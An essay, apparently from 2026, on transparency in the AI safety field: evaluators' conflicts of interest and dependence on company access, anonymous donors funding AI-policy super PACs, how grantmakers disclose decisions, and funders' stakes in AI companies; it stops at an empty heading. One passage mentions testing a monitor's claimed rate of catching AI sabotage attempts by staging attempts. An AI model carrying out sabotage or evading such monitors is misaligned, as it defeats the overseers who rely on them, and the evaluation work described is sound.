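Some conflicts of interest are easy to remove. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let an expert with a relevant industry tie discuss a medical guideline but not vote on the recommendations it affects. Similarly, an evaluator discussing a job with the company being evaluated could explain technical details and leave the conclusions to colleagues. In a small team, this might exclude the only person who understands a particular system from the conclusions, so the evaluator could instead agree to postpone the job discussions until the report is published.

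Dependence on access is harder to remove, because the companies decide whom to let in. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that external evaluators often get limited access to models and little information or time. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may get even less the next year, or the company may invite someone else. This can happen even when no money changes hands, so METR's refusal of company funding doesn't protect it. Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 can't solve this problem either, and he is probably right, since a promise by the evaluator doesn't restrain the company.

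The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, partly because companies now choose their own. Tech Policy Press published a different plan, under which the leading companies would pay into a common fund. The reason given is that philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support all the evaluations people want.

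Suppose five companies each pay $10 million a year into such a fund, and a board with no company members chooses the evaluators. An evaluator that criticises one company keeps its income, because that company can't cut the grant. But all five would still prefer lenient evaluators, and could threaten to leave the fund together. Under the plan, the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, would get the fund started, which would make an independent board especially important. A government levy would be safer because companies couldn't refuse to pay it, although officials who want their country to win an AI race may also prefer favourable results.

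### Open evidence before trusted judgments

Writing in a personal capacity in September 2026, Cotra gave a reason to rely less on anyone's independence. Cotra thought it was premature to discuss how outsiders could verify companies' safety claims and promises to slow down, because the claims were too vague to prove or disprove, and no company had published claims covering all the important questions about loss of control. Cotra thought investigators should first produce much more concrete evidence about the risk and publish as much of it as they can.

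Cotra expects published evidence to help companies learn about each other's methods in enough detail to try them, which rarely happens in private. Scientists outside the companies, who have much less to gain from faster development than company staff, could also join the debate about safety standards. Publication would also expose weak or overly friendly evaluators, because other researchers could identify tests the evaluators should have run.

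This last point answers part of Bak-Coleman's criticism. A reader who can examine the evidence has less need to know whether the evaluator once worked at OpenAI, just as a mathematician can check a proof even if its author has a financial interest in it.

Other proposals rely more on the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes rigorous audits that draw on secret company information, with four levels of assurance. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published five days after Cotra's essay, recommends verifying or falsifying developers' safety claims. If a company claims that its monitor catches 95% of sabotage attempts, Apollo's approach should work well, because evaluators can stage 200 attempts and count how many the monitor catches. If the company claims only to have "strong monitoring", there is little to falsify, and Cotra's more exploratory approach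 is likely to teach readers more. Both approaches need access to company secrets and differ mainly in how much of the evidence readers see afterwards.

Cotra concedes that readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, and that no investigation can publish everything. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in included an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Even so, Cotra thinks a careful reader's interpretation of that report is "about as good as mine". This is probably true of the evidence in the report, but less so of whatever METR left out. An evaluator who wanted to protect a company could choose 20 mild examples from 5,000 logs, and readers would see nothing wrong with any of them. Publishing the rule for choosing examples, or including a random sample, would make this much harder.

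Benchmarks need a different solution, because models could train on the questions if Epoch published them. Epoch has released only 12 FrontierMath problems. It could ask a few mathematicians with no ties to Epoch or OpenAI to check a random sample of the rest, and publish the error rate they find. Before the June 2026 correction, a sample of 20 would have contained about eight problems that Epoch later fixed or removed.

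## Undisclosed donors in AI safety election spending

METR discloses who its donors are but not how much each one gave. Public First Action, a campaign group that wants stronger AI safety rules, has named only one donor, Anthropic. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, it passed about $24 million to groups that buy advertisements supporting or opposing candidates for Congress. Anthropic says its gifts can't be used for that, so the money must have come from other donors, whose identities voters don't know.

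### How a donor stays anonymous

A super PAC is a political committee that can accept unlimited sums from people, companies and unions, as long as it spends the money independently of candidates. It must name its donors in filings to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the US tax code, is a nonprofit that promotes social welfare, for example by running polls or educational events. It can take part in elections as long as that isn't most of its work. It doesn't have to name its donors. According to Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?*, it also doesn't have to disclose how much it has raised until it files an annual report with the tax authorities.

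If an engineer gives $1 million to a super PAC, the engineer's name appears in the super PAC's next filing. If the engineer instead gives the money to a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, which later gives $1 million to the super PAC, the filing names only the nonprofit. People call this "dark money", and it is common in American politics. Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that at least $26 million behind a cluster of Democratic super PACs came from a nonprofit formed only weeks earlier. A watchdog has filed a federal complaint about it.

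Donors' names are especially useful when an advertisement doesn't reveal what its sponsor wants. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that many didn't mention AI. In Texas, super PACs funded by Public First Action backed a Republican, Carlos De La Cruz, and a Democrat, Colin Allred, in advertisements that didn't mention AI. A viewer could trace the money to Public First Action, but not to its donors.

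Ordinary disclosure can also come too late for voters. Dario Amodei gave $1 million directly to one of the network's super PACs on 4 May, and the press reported it in mid-July (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). By then the network's most expensive race, a Democratic primary in New York, was over.

### Following the money

Public First Action funds three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and Public First works with both parties. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. When announcing the second gift, Anthropic (2026) said that both were for public education and policy work, and that neither could be used to influence any candidate's election.

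In April, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* used the restriction on the first gift to calculate that at least $5.5 million in election money had come from unnamed donors. Anyone can repeat the calculation with the dated transfers in Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page of a website that tracks political spending. Public First Action gave its super PACs $50,000 in December 2025. In February 2026 it gave them $350,000 and $650,000 on the 17th, $1.5 million on the 23rd, and $1.5 million, $1 million and $500,000 on the 24th. None of this $5.55 million could have come from Anthropic, so other donors must have given at least that much.

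By 2 November, the day before the election, Koltai could count much more money in FEC filings. Public First Action had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to Public First.

| Period | Passed to super PACs | Anthropic money allowed for elections | Minimum from unnamed donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of March 2026 | $5.55 million | $0 | $5.55 million |
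| In filings available on 2 November 2026 | $24.3 million | $0 | $24.3 million |

The second total leaves out $4.3 million that Public First passed to the other two super PACs, because that money was already inside the network. It also leaves out any transfers that appeared in later filings.

Unnamed donors gave Public First Action much more than this for its work as a whole. *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (Axios, 2026) appeared on 30 June, when Anthropic had given only $20 million, so about $60 million had come from others. Some of the group's money pays for work other than direct election spending. For example, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a campaign to win Republican support for AI safeguards.

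Anthropic's restriction keeps its own money out of election spending, but that money can still free up other funds for elections. If Anthropic pays for $15 million of public education, Public First Action can save $15 million from other donors for its super PACs. And because elections can't be most of a 501(c)(4)'s work, each extra dollar it spends on education lets it spend up to one more dollar on elections. The $24.3 million is therefore a sound minimum for the unnamed donors, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had no effect on the election.

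### A transparency group with secret donors

Public First Action wants AI companies to be more open, and lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top policy issue. Transformer found it ironic that the group was hiding who paid for its election work. It also noted that the super PACs' named donors came largely from effective altruism and AI safety circles, which greatly value candour.

Transformer is not a hostile critic, since it gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. It also accepted that the two kinds of transparency have different purposes. The public needs information about AI models to judge whether they are dangerous, and information about campaign donors to see who is influencing elections and to prevent corruption. Someone could consistently demand transparency about models and care much less about transparency about donors. But in both cases outsiders need the information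 to check a powerful organisation's claims about itself.

The criticism is strongest for the money that went to super PACs. A donor who pays for a poll or a lecture has less influence over who holds office, and according to Transformer, such work arguably didn't need the same openness.

Public First Action told Transformer that its general policy is not to comment on its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, defended using a 501(c)(4) in this way, saying it "seems pretty standard". Cohen had given $500,000 and was the network's largest named individual donor in April. The practice is standard, but radical transparency requires a reason for each secret, and it isn't enough that other political groups do the same.

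### Reasons for anonymity

A donor could give better reasons for staying anonymous, although neither Public First Action nor Cohen gave them to Transformer. The donor might fear retaliation from the government or an employer, or harassment by strangers. They might also think that disclosing donors would weaken their side while its opponents kept their own donors secret.

Some evidence suggests that powerful people pay attention to donations. Transformer cites an NBC News report that the industry's gifts to Leading the Future, the largest super PAC network on its side, had annoyed the White House. The network supported Democrats as well as Republicans. People at OpenAI have a more personal reason to worry. Brad Carson, one of Public First Action's leaders, had been talking to wealthy donors at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Gizmodo. An OpenAI employee who gave to Public First Action would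 be opposing their own company's president, Greg Brockman, who is one of Leading the Future's biggest donors.

*Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* reports that OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to AI safety nonprofits in 2025. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company found it suspicious that several groups had opposed its restructuring after Elon Musk sued it. This shows that opposing an AI company can bring an organisation legal trouble. It is weaker evidence of risk to individual donors, because the subpoenas arose from a lawsuit rather than campaign gifts.

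Public attacks on known funders are easier to find. David Sacks, an investor and adviser to President Trump, complained of "propaganda money", which Fortune (2025) explained came largely from effective altruists. When Transformer asked Leamer, a pro-industry advocate, for comment on another story, he attacked the magazine's funders (Transformer, *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*). Transformer publishes a full list of its funders.

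Johnston tried to measure the wider backlash after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect over 10,000 posts on X and sort them into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" and criticising METR. Each became much more common immediately after the resignation. The accounts promoting them included Leading the Future, the White House and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that helps fund Leading the Future. Some frequent critics had no known ties to the industry.

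Johnston searched for accounts spreading these attacks, a method that can identify loud critics but can't show what share of all criticism came from the industry. Coxon's announcement had 173 million views, and a message that widely seen would attract many critics even without coordination. Johnston also writes for Model Republic, a publication of the Midas Project, which campaigns on AI. Still, the analysis gives a donor good reason to expect unpleasant attention.

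Some donors still gave under their own names. Citation Needed lists six Anthropic employees, including Amodei, who together gave the super PACs about $3.15 million. Their employer publicly supports AI regulation, so they probably had less to fear than someone at OpenAI or at a firm that depends on government contracts.

Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing AI safeguards. Cohen similarly wanted to counter the industry's spending. These are reasons to donate, and both Anthropic and Cohen did so openly.

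### What the other side discloses

Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC, names its donors, so the fear that disclosure would disarm only the safety side is less persuasive. Koltai found that the super PAC had received $125 million from Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders.

| Group | Names its donors? | Money for elections | What outsiders can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
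| Public First Action | Only Anthropic | At least $24.3 million to super PACs | Who gave that money |
| Leading the Future | Yes | About $52 million paid out, mostly to its own super PACs | Some details of its spending |
| Build American AI | Only Leading the Future is known | Nothing to super PACs as of April 2026 | Its other donors |
| Innovation Council Action | No | None that Transformer could find | All its donors |

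Leading the Future is less open about where its money goes. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's finding that the super PAC had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges this broke the FEC's disclosure rules. Donors' names can also be less informative than they seem. The Brockmans give in a "personal capacity", which lets OpenAI say it is staying out of the elections. Transformer reports that the AI company Perplexity, which can't spend on elections because it is a government contractor, gave $100,000 through a technically separate company.

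Leading the Future also funds Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that almost certainly has other donors. Innovation Council Action, another 501(c)(4), is even more secretive. It launched in March 2026, promising to spend $100 million on the midterms in support of Trump's AI policies, but a related PAC closed without raising or spending anything.

In November, *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (Hashim, 2026) used a Utah company filing to identify two of Innovation Council Action's three directors as senior executives at Craft Ventures, the investment firm Sacks founded. Craft said it wasn't a donor and that its employees could serve on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. The filing shows who is responsible for the group, but not who funds it or whether the $100 million ever existed.

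Both nonprofits may also have paid influencers to reach voters. In Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, Philip Dowdell traced shortened links in posts on X and found that many passed through a tracking address used by Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays influencers. At least two dozen campaigns were about AI, and most of the posts weren't labelled as paid. One was labelled as an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI. Others promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, which suggests a connection but doesn't prove that the group paid.

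The industry's side therefore keeps plenty secret, but Public First Action disclosed less about who funded the super PACs than its main opponent did.

### Would Public First Action lose by disclosing alone?

Naming its donors did hurt Leading the Future, because opponents can raise money more easily when they can point to a billionaire. Cohen said that "the OpenAI/a16z PAC" had particularly motivated him to give, and Public First Action's organisers attributed their fundraising surge to a backlash against the industry's spending.

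By naming its donors, Public First Action could lose some of them and give its opponents people to attack. If a third of the $24.3 million had come from people who would have refused to be named, disclosure would have cost its super PACs $8.1 million, about what Leading the Future spent in the June primary against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law. But it is hard to say what the extra money would have achieved. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the Public First network spent about $15 million supporting Bores, who lost to another candidate who had campaigned on AI safety.

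Election results don't settle the matter either. Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats, and that most Republicans backed by either side lost. Leading the Future named its donors and did badly in the elections, but the unpopularity of AI and data centres could easily explain that.

Secrecy also does harm, some of it to Anthropic. Citation Needed describes the Public First network as "funded chiefly by the AI company Anthropic", although Anthropic had supplied about a quarter of the $80 million raised by June and none of its gifts could go to the super PACs. When only one large donor is known, people naturally assume it gave most of the money. If the other donors have no connection to Anthropic, naming them would correct that assumption. If many are Anthropic employees or investors, naming them would make the network look more like a company project, and voters would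 have good reason to want to know that.

Public First Action's secrecy about its donors also harms other AI safety organisations, which had no say in it. The critics whom Johnston studied tell people to look at where the money comes from, and METR can't answer for Public First Action's donors. Because the anonymous donors get all of the privacy while the rest of the field shares the suspicion, Public First Action is likely to keep more secrets than would be best for the field as a whole.

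A disclosure law that applied to everyone would remove the disadvantage of being the first to name donors. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) calls for stronger transparency rules that would make election money easier to trace, whichever side it supports. Public First Action could back such a law without revealing its donors before the law took effect.

Public First Action could also separate its donors by purpose. Donors who wanted to stay anonymous could pay for education and polling, and only donors who agreed to be named could fund the super PACs. Naming past donors only after the election would protect campaign plans, but it wouldn't help donors who fear an administration that remains in office. For them, the group could publish totals without names, such as how much of the $24.3 million came from employees of AI companies and how much from its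 five largest donors.

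## What the funders disclose about themselves

Most of the big AI safety funders are more open than Public First Action's unnamed donors. Outsiders can usually learn which organisations these funders fund and how much they give. It is much harder to learn why they chose one project over another, whom they turned down, or whether their earlier grants achieved anything.

Funders' disclosure practices vary a lot. Coefficient Giving employs specialists who investigate projects and advise Good Ventures (the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz) and other donors on which grants to make. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs funding rounds in which a panel of evaluators advises wealthy donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Manifund is a website where people describe a project and ask for money. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants, many to individuals,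 until its managers closed it in August 2026.

### What a reader can learn about a grant

Until November 2025 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, kept one public database of grants. One entry recorded $3.6 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2025 for "AI Trends and Impacts Research". Entries like this let readers add up what the funder gave to universities, but did not show what doubts its staff had.

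The LTFF gave Adam Shimi a sixtieth of that sum for a year of independent safety research, and explained the decision over several paragraphs in EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021). The evaluator, Adam Gleave, liked Shimi's review of earlier research on goal-directedness in AI. Gleave mainly worried that Shimi's previous work, in a different field, had only six citations. The report also notes that Evan Hubinger, who was mentoring Shimi for about an hour a week, took no part in the vote.

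Some entries in *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) include second thoughts. Linchuan Zhang recommended $200,000 in early 2022 for three people building Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money, and soon felt very good about it. By June 2023 Zhang was less sure, partly because money had become scarcer and the grant could have paid for something else. Oliver Habryka explains why he approved $220,000 for a researcher whose general approach he thought unpromising. The researcher had produced more insight than he expected, and he wanted to reward work that proved him partly wrong.

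Explanations like these can reassure people who disagree with the grants. One reader, whose organisation treats patients in rural Uganda, found it hard to accept $100,000 for one person's six months of safety research, but wrote that the detailed reasons made them more comfortable with a field that can look like a black box.

SFF discloses more about who gives the advice. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names nine of the twelve people who advised Tallinn that year. The six in the main group included Soares and Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive. MIRI has received SFF money, so a reader can reasonably ask whether either of them had a say in any decision about MIRI. The other three evaluators stayed anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether they have similar ties to applicants.

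SFF's method makes it hard to write a single explanation for a grant. In its S-Process, each evaluator ranks the projects, and each donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator. If donors giving $9 million and $3 million in a round both want to support the same $400,000 project, they pay $300,000 and $100,000. A grant can therefore result from several people's rankings, each made for different reasons.

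Applicants on Manifund post their requests publicly before they receive funding. Manifund's *Long-Term Future Fund* page lists the MATS training programme under the name of its organiser, Ryan Kidd, with $290,000 raised. Anyone can see what Kidd asked people to support, but the request doesn't show why donors gave.

| Funder | Example | What outsiders learn | What a rejected applicant learns |
|---|---|---|---|
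| Coefficient Giving | $3.6 million to MIT | Recipient, subject, amount and year; longer explanations of some grants | In one published case, brief reasons by email |
| LTFF | $60,000 to Adam Shimi | The amount, reasons, doubts and who stood aside | In one published case, only a standard letter |
| SFF | $903,000 to MIRI in 2020, by MIRI's account | Most evaluators' names | Anonymous comments, with one chance to ask questions |
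| Manifund | $290,000 raised for MATS | The organiser, the pitch and the total | How much the project raised |

### Grants without names

Even the LTFF left a fair number of grants out of its public reports. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees asked it not to publish reports about their grants, which totalled $1.41 million, or about $27,000 each on average. *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports that over the next 11 months, 13 more grantees asked for the same and 25 asked for anonymous reports.

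Few of these requests were about infohazards. Someone at the fund wrote that most applicants who wanted privacy were trying to avoid a public link with effective altruism or its causes, and didn't want "to hide behind infohazards as an excuse". Avoiding that link is a decent reason for a student who may change careers after a $10,000 grant but, as one donor pointed out, a much weaker one for someone receiving $200,000 a year.

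The fund also considered letting donors restrict their money to public grants. Suppose 10% of the money goes to private grants, and the donors of 80% of it insist on public ones. The other donors' 20% would have to cover all the private grants, so half of their money would go to projects they couldn't read about. Some of them might then restrict their money too.

A funder can explain a grant without naming the recipient. In 2021 the LTFF gave $41,869 to an anonymous doctoral student for expenses such as home office equipment and a cleaner. Gleave estimated that $20,000 a year would buy two to eight extra hours of research a week, at $50 to $200 an hour, and said which of those prices seemed worth paying. Other funders could use this reasoning without knowing the student's name. But the report also gave the student's university and supervisor, so colleagues could probably guess who the student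 was.

### Why Open Philanthropy became less open

Open Philanthropy at first followed GiveWell's disclosure habits. According to its *Why we don't write in detail about every grant*, Open Philanthropy published in-depth accounts of most grants until September 2016. It also published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, and wrote candidly about the possible downsides of new hires.

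In *Challenges of Transparency*, Karnofsky (2014) explained why other foundations rarely did anything similar. A funder can't describe how a grant went without describing the organisation that received it. If the funder writes that a charity hired too slowly, the charity may lose other donors, and good organisations may avoid a funder that publishes such criticism. Karnofsky and his colleagues therefore let organisations comment on drafts, sometimes for months. Some charities could withdraw after reading a draft, and the public then saw only a note that they had declined to take part.

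At that point Karnofsky still thought openness was worth the trouble. Arguing over drafts with grantees corrected mistakes in the staff's thinking. Readers rarely checked everything, but they trusted the work more because they could pick any surprising claim and follow the reasoning behind it.

By 2016, Karnofsky had given up on explaining every Open Philanthropy grant. In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (2016), he argued that GiveWell needed to justify its recommendations because it existed to advise the public, while Open Philanthropy existed to give money well and could share its general lessons without defending each decision.

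AI was one of his main examples. He had spent more than 70 hours, on top of other people's time, on two posts about why the risks of AI deserved philanthropic money, and they still gave only an outline. The full case depended on long conversations with experts, and readers who saw only the outline sent few helpful criticisms. Some people were likely to see the funder as alarmist and others as obsessed with technology. In policy work, opponents could learn from a detailed explanation what a grantee planned to do next. Staff had also started writing separate documents for internal use, so writing a public account was now extra work.

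These are good reasons not to write five pages about every small grant. The complaint about unhelpful criticism is less convincing, because readers can't find the flaw in an argument they haven't seen. Karnofsky relied instead on the people who knew each subject best. In AI safety, many of those people received Open Philanthropy's money or hoped to, which gave them a reason to soften their criticism.

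Open Philanthropy kept publishing the date, amount and recipient of most grants, but Karnofsky expected to delay even these details in rare cases, for example if publication would reveal tactics or lead to harassment. He also began to avoid the word "transparency" because it suggested that the funder would disclose nearly everything.

Coefficient Giving completed its move away from radical transparency when it took its new name in 2025. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that "radical transparency didn't scale well" as the organisation grew, and that openness is now one value among several. Each fund now has its own page of featured grants, which replaces the shared database. A short selection is easier for a newcomer to understand, but a researcher who wants to know what share of AI safety money goes to universities needs the full list.

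The fund pages add the names of donors who agree to be named. This matters more than it used to. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026) that Coefficient directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025, roughly a fifth of its giving.

### What the largest funder won't fund

If a small foundation refuses to fund a certain kind of project, the people who want to run it can ask someone else, but they have far fewer alternatives when the refusal comes from the funder that provides most of the field's money.

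Around the start of 2025, Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, clarified in a post what it did and didn't fund. He wrote that most of the guesses he had heard about its refusals were wrong. Open Philanthropy often declined good projects because another funder suited them better or it had other priorities that quarter. It also advised more than 20 donors besides Good Ventures, and had helped move tens of millions of dollars of their money in the past year. He called policy work aimed at conservatives especially urgent and neglected, and said his team regularly recommended such projects to "several funders".

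One reader noticed that he hadn't said whether Good Ventures was among them. The reader thought donors were entitled to avoid causes that conflicted with their values, but that an "800-pound gorilla funder" should be open about doing so. Someone who cared about an excluded area might decide to earn money for it instead of working in it, and anyone planning to start an organisation there needed to know that its main potential funder would not support it.

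Muehlhauser then confirmed that Good Ventures had said earlier that it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He added that the boundary was fuzzy and might move, and he didn't think the news should change many people's plans. He said other donors had millions of dollars available, maybe tens of millions, and he thought promising projects were scarcer than money.

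Another participant disputed this. They thought Good Ventures still supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and that few people would start conservative projects while the biggest donor wasn't funding them. They also suspected that publicly criticising Good Ventures made a grant less likely. Muehlhauser rejected the 95% figure, particularly for his own team, but neither of them published a breakdown that would settle the question.

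The reader had the better argument. Muehlhauser may have been right that other money was available, but a founder had to know about the exclusion before taking that into account. It came out because someone read his wording very carefully. A sentence on the funder's website would have been fairer to people who don't follow forum comments. Good Ventures might have attracted political criticism for publishing it, but probably not much more than it risked by letting people find out this way.

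### The Center for AI Policy's complaint

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws until it ran out of money in 2025. Its director then wrote a series of seven forum posts about the field's funders. A week before publishing the last one in June, the director sent it to five of them: Open Philanthropy, SFF, the LTFF, Longview Philanthropy and Macroscopic Ventures.

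The director had estimated that American AI governance employed three researchers for every advocate, and thought the ratio should be reversed. The director looked for a cause in the funders' own teams, using LinkedIn and staff biographies. Those teams had about four people with an academic background for every one with political experience. Almost nobody working on AI safety grants had made grants outside effective altruism. One person had spent a decade fundraising for an ordinary charity, and a few others had worked at such charities in other roles.

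The census left out people who made grants for other causes, such as someone at Longview who had spent ten years running nuclear security grants at a large foundation. Such people could presumably advise their colleagues. The bigger problem is that a lack of outside experience doesn't show that the decisions were bad, though it does make it more likely that these teams have overlooked methods that are standard at other foundations.

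The director missed written scoring more than any other method. For five years the director had helped run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties. A housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing the flats it had promised, three for enrolling its clients in health insurance and two for raising their incomes. Independent judges scored anything that needed judgment, and the organisers published the final scores.

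The rejections CAIP received were much vaguer. Open Philanthropy wrote that CAIP didn't meet its "especially high bar" for groups of its legal type, for which money was scarce. It praised CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its "political aptitudes" and found its lobbying record too weak. Longview said only that it knew of more promising projects than its donors could fund. The LTFF sent a standard letter. One SFF evaluator, who admitted "I'm not a DC insider", relied mainly on what people in Washington said.

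Several funders sent corrections to the draft, but the director thought its main point still held. Two people at the LTFF gave reasons for working informally. One said that no functional fund had formal criteria, which the homelessness competitions seem to disprove. The other had once wanted to compare projects by "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A project that lowered the risk by 0.01% would score 100. This person later decided that such estimates were too hard to get right and that funders mostly had to use their judgment.

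That is a fair answer to the request for precise scores because, while a county can count flats, nobody can count the catastrophes that a meeting with a senator prevented. Another grantmaker worried that advocates would chase the targets, perhaps by holding hundreds of useless meetings. The director replied that funders could also score the quality of meetings, and could overrule a score if they explained why.

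Much simpler steps would have helped CAIP. The LTFF's managers already scored applications from -5 to +5, and at one point funded those that averaged above 2.9. They could have told each applicant its score, so that an organisation that got 2.7 might try again and one that got -1 would know to look elsewhere. Open Philanthropy had published six general criteria, including an applicant's record and strategic judgment, and could have said which of them CAIP failed to meet.

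The director had just lost an organisation and its staff, and so had a strong reason to blame the funders. Open Philanthropy's email was also more informative than the director acknowledged, because it named a specific weakness. Publishing that criticism while CAIP was still looking for money would have hurt its chances with other funders, which is the problem Karnofsky described in 2014. Funders could avoid this by explaining refusals in private and publishing only totals. For example, a funder might report that 40 advocacy groups applied, that it funded three, and that the most common reason for refusal was a weak record with legislators.

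### Who checks the funders

Donors lost the most detailed of these accounts when the LTFF closed. The fund had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. Caleb Parikh, who led it, explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that its managers had other work they thought was more valuable. He had also found that unusual grants, such as those to individuals or companies, created legal and reputational risks for CEA, which housed the fund, and that these risks were affecting which grants he was willing to consider.

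Parikh disclosed a possible conflict of interest too. The managers planned to distribute up to three quarters of the remaining money mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new joint funding round that Habryka had started while he was an LTFF manager. Lightcone normally charges a 5% fee but waived it for this money. The waiver makes this a good example of disclosure combined with a remedy, although Habryka's project still gained a large contributor.

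The replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, describes itself as "transparent by default" in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. It plans to list public grants in a database, include private ones only in totals, and explain a representative sample of its decisions in quarterly reports. It promised the first report by the end of 2026. Lowe Lundin, who runs the fund, asked people to judge it by those reports rather than by the announcement.

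Donors could also rely on outside reviews of funders, but few are available. Giving What We Can assesses funds to help its donors choose between them. In 2026 it approached eight candidates that work on catastrophic risks, and only one, a Longview fund for nuclear weapons policy, was ready for an evaluation, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026). The Transformative AI Fund has agreed to an evaluation in early 2027, when it will have made enough grants to assess, and until then its donors are mostly trusting its staff.

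### Shares in AI companies

Some funders of AI safety work have also invested in AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Moskovitz made much of his fortune from Facebook, now Meta, which also builds AI models.

Suppose a donor owns $4 billion of shares in an AI company and gives $100 million a year to safety organisations. If one of those organisations publishes a report that lowers the company's share price by 5%, the donor loses $200 million, twice the yearly gift. Even a donor who plans to give all the shares away has a conflict of interest, because the loss leaves them less to spend on safety.

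There is no evidence here that a shareholding has changed a grant. Muehlhauser wrote that AI companies were creating "enormous risks to humanity" and that their precautions were inadequate. He also said that several grantees regularly criticised the companies, and that such criticism was too rare. This counts against the simplest suspicion, that the funders pay grantees to keep quiet about the companies. But a shareholder can more easily accept harsh criticism of a company than a campaign to stop it from training new models, and outsiders can't see which campaigns the funders rejected.

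Expected donations could make the problem bigger. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, predicted in September 2026 that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public as planned. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports this prediction and argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is starting to depend on what those companies are worth. One of Stan's examples is Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in and has a $36 million grant from Coefficient.

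Redwood already has that grant, so it doesn't need a successful listing to keep working. Stan's argument applies better to organisations planning around money that hasn't arrived. The Transformative AI Fund, for instance, wants to help start new organisations now because it is betting on a surge in donations. If the shares fell by half, some of those organisations might have to lay off staff just as the companies were cutting their own safety teams. A funder that hopes to advise newly rich Anthropic employees also has a reason not to annoy them, even if it owns no shares.

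When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it publicly disclosed that Karnofsky lived with two of OpenAI's researchers, one of them Dario Amodei, and was engaged to Amodei's sister. Funders could disclose shares in the same way, by noting beside each relevant grant whether its donor has a stake in an AI company and roughly how large it is. They could also publish what proportion of their income comes from AI companies' staff and investors. Donors may not want strangers to know what they own, but a range such as "$100 million to $500 million" would give readers most of the information they need.

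## Paying grantees to be open

Besides disclosing more about themselves, funders can make their grantees more open by refusing money to organisations that won't publish their results, or by paying extra to those that do. These incentives may be needed because reports cost money, some organisations have no evidence to publish, and readers misjudge both silence and candour. These problems weaken an old argument in economics that organisations will disclose without incentives because those that stay silent will look worse than those that don't.

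### Why silence ought to look bad

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied sellers who know more than their customers, in 1981 papers cited in a VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure. They described a process that economists call unravelling, which applies just as well to grantees.

Suppose 100 grantees range evenly in quality from 0 to 100. Each knows its own quality and can prove it for free, but the funder can't learn it any other way. The funder pays $1,000 for each point of quality it expects. At first it expects a silent grantee to have the average quality, 50, and pays it $50,000. A grantee with a quality of 80 can get $80,000 by disclosing, so it does, and so does every other grantee above 50.

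The funder now knows that the silent grantees are all between 0 and 50, and expects them to average 25. That gives everyone above 25 a reason to disclose. The funder's estimate for those who stay silent then drops to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on, until only the worst grantee has nothing to gain by disclosing.

The argument depends on organisations being able to prove what they disclose. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, assumes that whatever a firm discloses is true, for instance because an auditor has certified it. An AI safety group can prove fairly easily that it published six papers, but it would be much harder to prove that it gave the real reason a seventh project failed.

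### What a bonus changes

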